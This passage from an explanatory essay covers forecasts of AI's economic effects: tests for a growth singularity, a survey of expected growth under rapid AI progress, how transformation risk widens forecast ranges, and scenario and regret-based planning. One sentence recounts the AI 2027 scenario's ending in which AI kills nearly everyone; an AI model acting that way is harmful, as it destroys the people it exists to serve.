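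Most of the tests gave no sign of a singularity. Capital's share of income was rising, as was the share of computing and software in all capital, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century or more away.

The test of capital's share also applies to forecasts. If machines did nearly all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners, and Dynan and colleagues cite Korinek and Lockwood's prediction that AI will bring this about. American workers now receive about 55% of output. Even if AI advances rapidly, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expects them to receive 45% in 2050, and the median AI expert expects 40%. Either drop would be large but would leave the economy far from a singularity in Nordhaus's sense.

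Nordhaus's tests can show that a transformation has begun, but they cannot rule out a later one. If growth takes off only after AI can do nearly every task, the statistics might look normal until shortly before it does.

### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of the American economy, both overall and under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030 and matches them on cost and reliability. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

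The table shows median forecasts for annual growth between 2045 and 2049. The last column gives each group's median low and high estimates. Respondents saw a 10% chance that growth would fall below their low estimate and a 10% chance that it would exceed their high estimate.

| Group | Overall | Rapid scenario | Range in rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
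| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

All four groups expect faster growth than official forecasters do. For the late 2040s, the CBO projects 1.3% and the OECD 1.6%. But no group's median is close to 30%, even in the rapid scenario. The economists' median in that scenario is 3.5%, which is below the average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. Growth of 3.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies.

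Economists expect bigger changes in work and wealth. In the rapid scenario, they expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall to AI, which is about 10 million lost jobs. They attribute the rest mainly to ageing and other trends. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth, up from 71% in 2023.

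The main reason economists gave for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Economists also mentioned ageing, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. These are good reasons to expect a delay. But people had to learn to use those earlier technologies, and AI that surpassed people at most tasks could do much of that work itself. The Lucas critique applies because the historical rate of adoption may depend on how quickly people learn, a limit that such AI would remove.

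Economists disagreed more about what advanced AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so forecasts of growth in 2050 would still differ widely even if everyone knew what AI could do in 2030.

Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Karger and colleagues adjusted the economists' results for experience and region, which made little difference, but they could not adjust for everything that might affect who completed the survey.

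### How a possible transformation widens the range

The next illustration uses invented numbers. An ordinary economic model gives a range for output in 2050 that has a 90% chance of containing the true figure if no transformation occurs. If AI does transform the economy, that chance is only 20%. With a 40% chance of transformation, the range is right

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%

of the time. Someone who relied on it would be wrong almost four times as often as they expected.

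Transformative AI would affect some forecasts more than others. It would probably change world population in 2050 much less than output, so the table also shows a range that would still contain the actual value 80% of the time after a transformation.

| Chance of transformation | Range for output is right | Range for population is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% | 89% |
| 20% | 76% | 88% |
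| 40% | 62% | 86% |
| 60% | 48% | 84% |

The 40% in the example happens to match the rough overall chance of AGI by 2050 implied by the expert panel's forecasts, but the two probabilities are for different events. AGI might arrive in 2048 and change little by 2050, or less general AI might transform the economy before AGI arrives.

A forecaster could widen the range so that it is right 90% of the time overall. Even if the wider range were always right without a transformation, it would still have to be right 75% of the time with one, and the forecaster cannot tell from past data how wide that range would have to be.

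Averaging the two possibilities would be even less helpful. On the OECD's figures, the world economy in 2050 would be about 1.8 times its present size. If there is a 60% chance of that and a 40% chance of a tenfold increase, the average is about five times the present size, which would not happen in either case.

### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

Planners can avoid this problem by keeping the possibilities separate. Karger and colleagues' respondents gave different growth forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. At the end of 2030, someone can judge which scenario fits best and compare its forecasts for 2030, and later for 2050, with official statistics. If AI progress is slow or moderate, nobody will be able to test the economists' forecasts for rapid progress.

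*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes in detail one way AI might automate coding by early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which companies and governments slow down and one in which they keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone. The co-authors thought this timing was plausible, but several expected it to take longer.

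Because *AI 2027* gives dates for so many events, readers can check it long before 2050. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind it, released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. By mid-2026, the group had moved its dates slightly earlier. These revisions mainly concern timing. If AI automated coding in 2030 instead of 2027, that delay would not by itself show that the later events in the story were unlikely.

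Forethought's scenario, in which AI compresses a century of progress into ten years, has no fixed starting date. If it had begun, each year should bring roughly ten ordinary years of progress. New medicines, materials and sources of energy would be better evidence of this than new software, because they require experiments and factories, while AI can do and check most software work on a computer. If discoveries came ten times as fast but useful products did not, that would suggest that bottlenecks were holding progress back.

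Dynan and colleagues use four simpler scenarios for the American budget and do not assign them probabilities, which they think would be exceedingly difficult. In the mildest, productivity grows by an extra half a percentage point a year and everyone gains in proportion to their income. In the most disruptive, it grows by an extra percentage point a year, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the gains go to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Official statistics on productivity, employment and income will show which scenario the country is closest to, although it may take several years to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary fluctuations.

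### Choices that work in many futures

Planners call it deep uncertainty when nobody can agree on the probabilities. In that situation, they can look for a choice that turns out reasonably well in every scenario. Dynan and colleagues think such policies would be especially valuable for AI. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for deep uncertainty called robust decision making. They test a plan in many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and change it to cope with them.

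A simple way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future would have. In the invented example below, a government facing possible job losses from AI can do nothing, start a large permanent programme now, or pass a law that starts payments automatically if job losses reach a set level. The table shows the total cost to society in billions of dollars, with regret in brackets.

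| Plan | Few job losses | Gradual job losses | Rapid job losses | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 60 (30) | 200 (120) | 120 |
| Permanent programme now | 90 (90) | 70 (40) | 80 (0) | 90 |
| Automatic payments | 5 (5) | 30 (0) | 110 (30) | 30 |

Automatic payments are the best plan in only one of the three futures, but their largest regret is by far the smallest of any plan. The government can reach this conclusion without estimating how likely each future is, but it still has to choose which futures to include. If it leaves out the one that happens, the plan may fail badly.

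Plans can also include decisions to make later. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan for London's flood defences ties major upgrades to how fast the sea rises, so engineers can bring them forward or delay them. Retirement policy could work similarly. The United States has raised the age for full Social Security benefits from 65 to 67, which saves money and keeps people working longer. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, the government might want to lower the age again to free up jobs for younger workers. A pension law could specify what lasting fall in employment would trigger that change, so that nobody has to guess in 2026 how many workers the economy will need in 2050.
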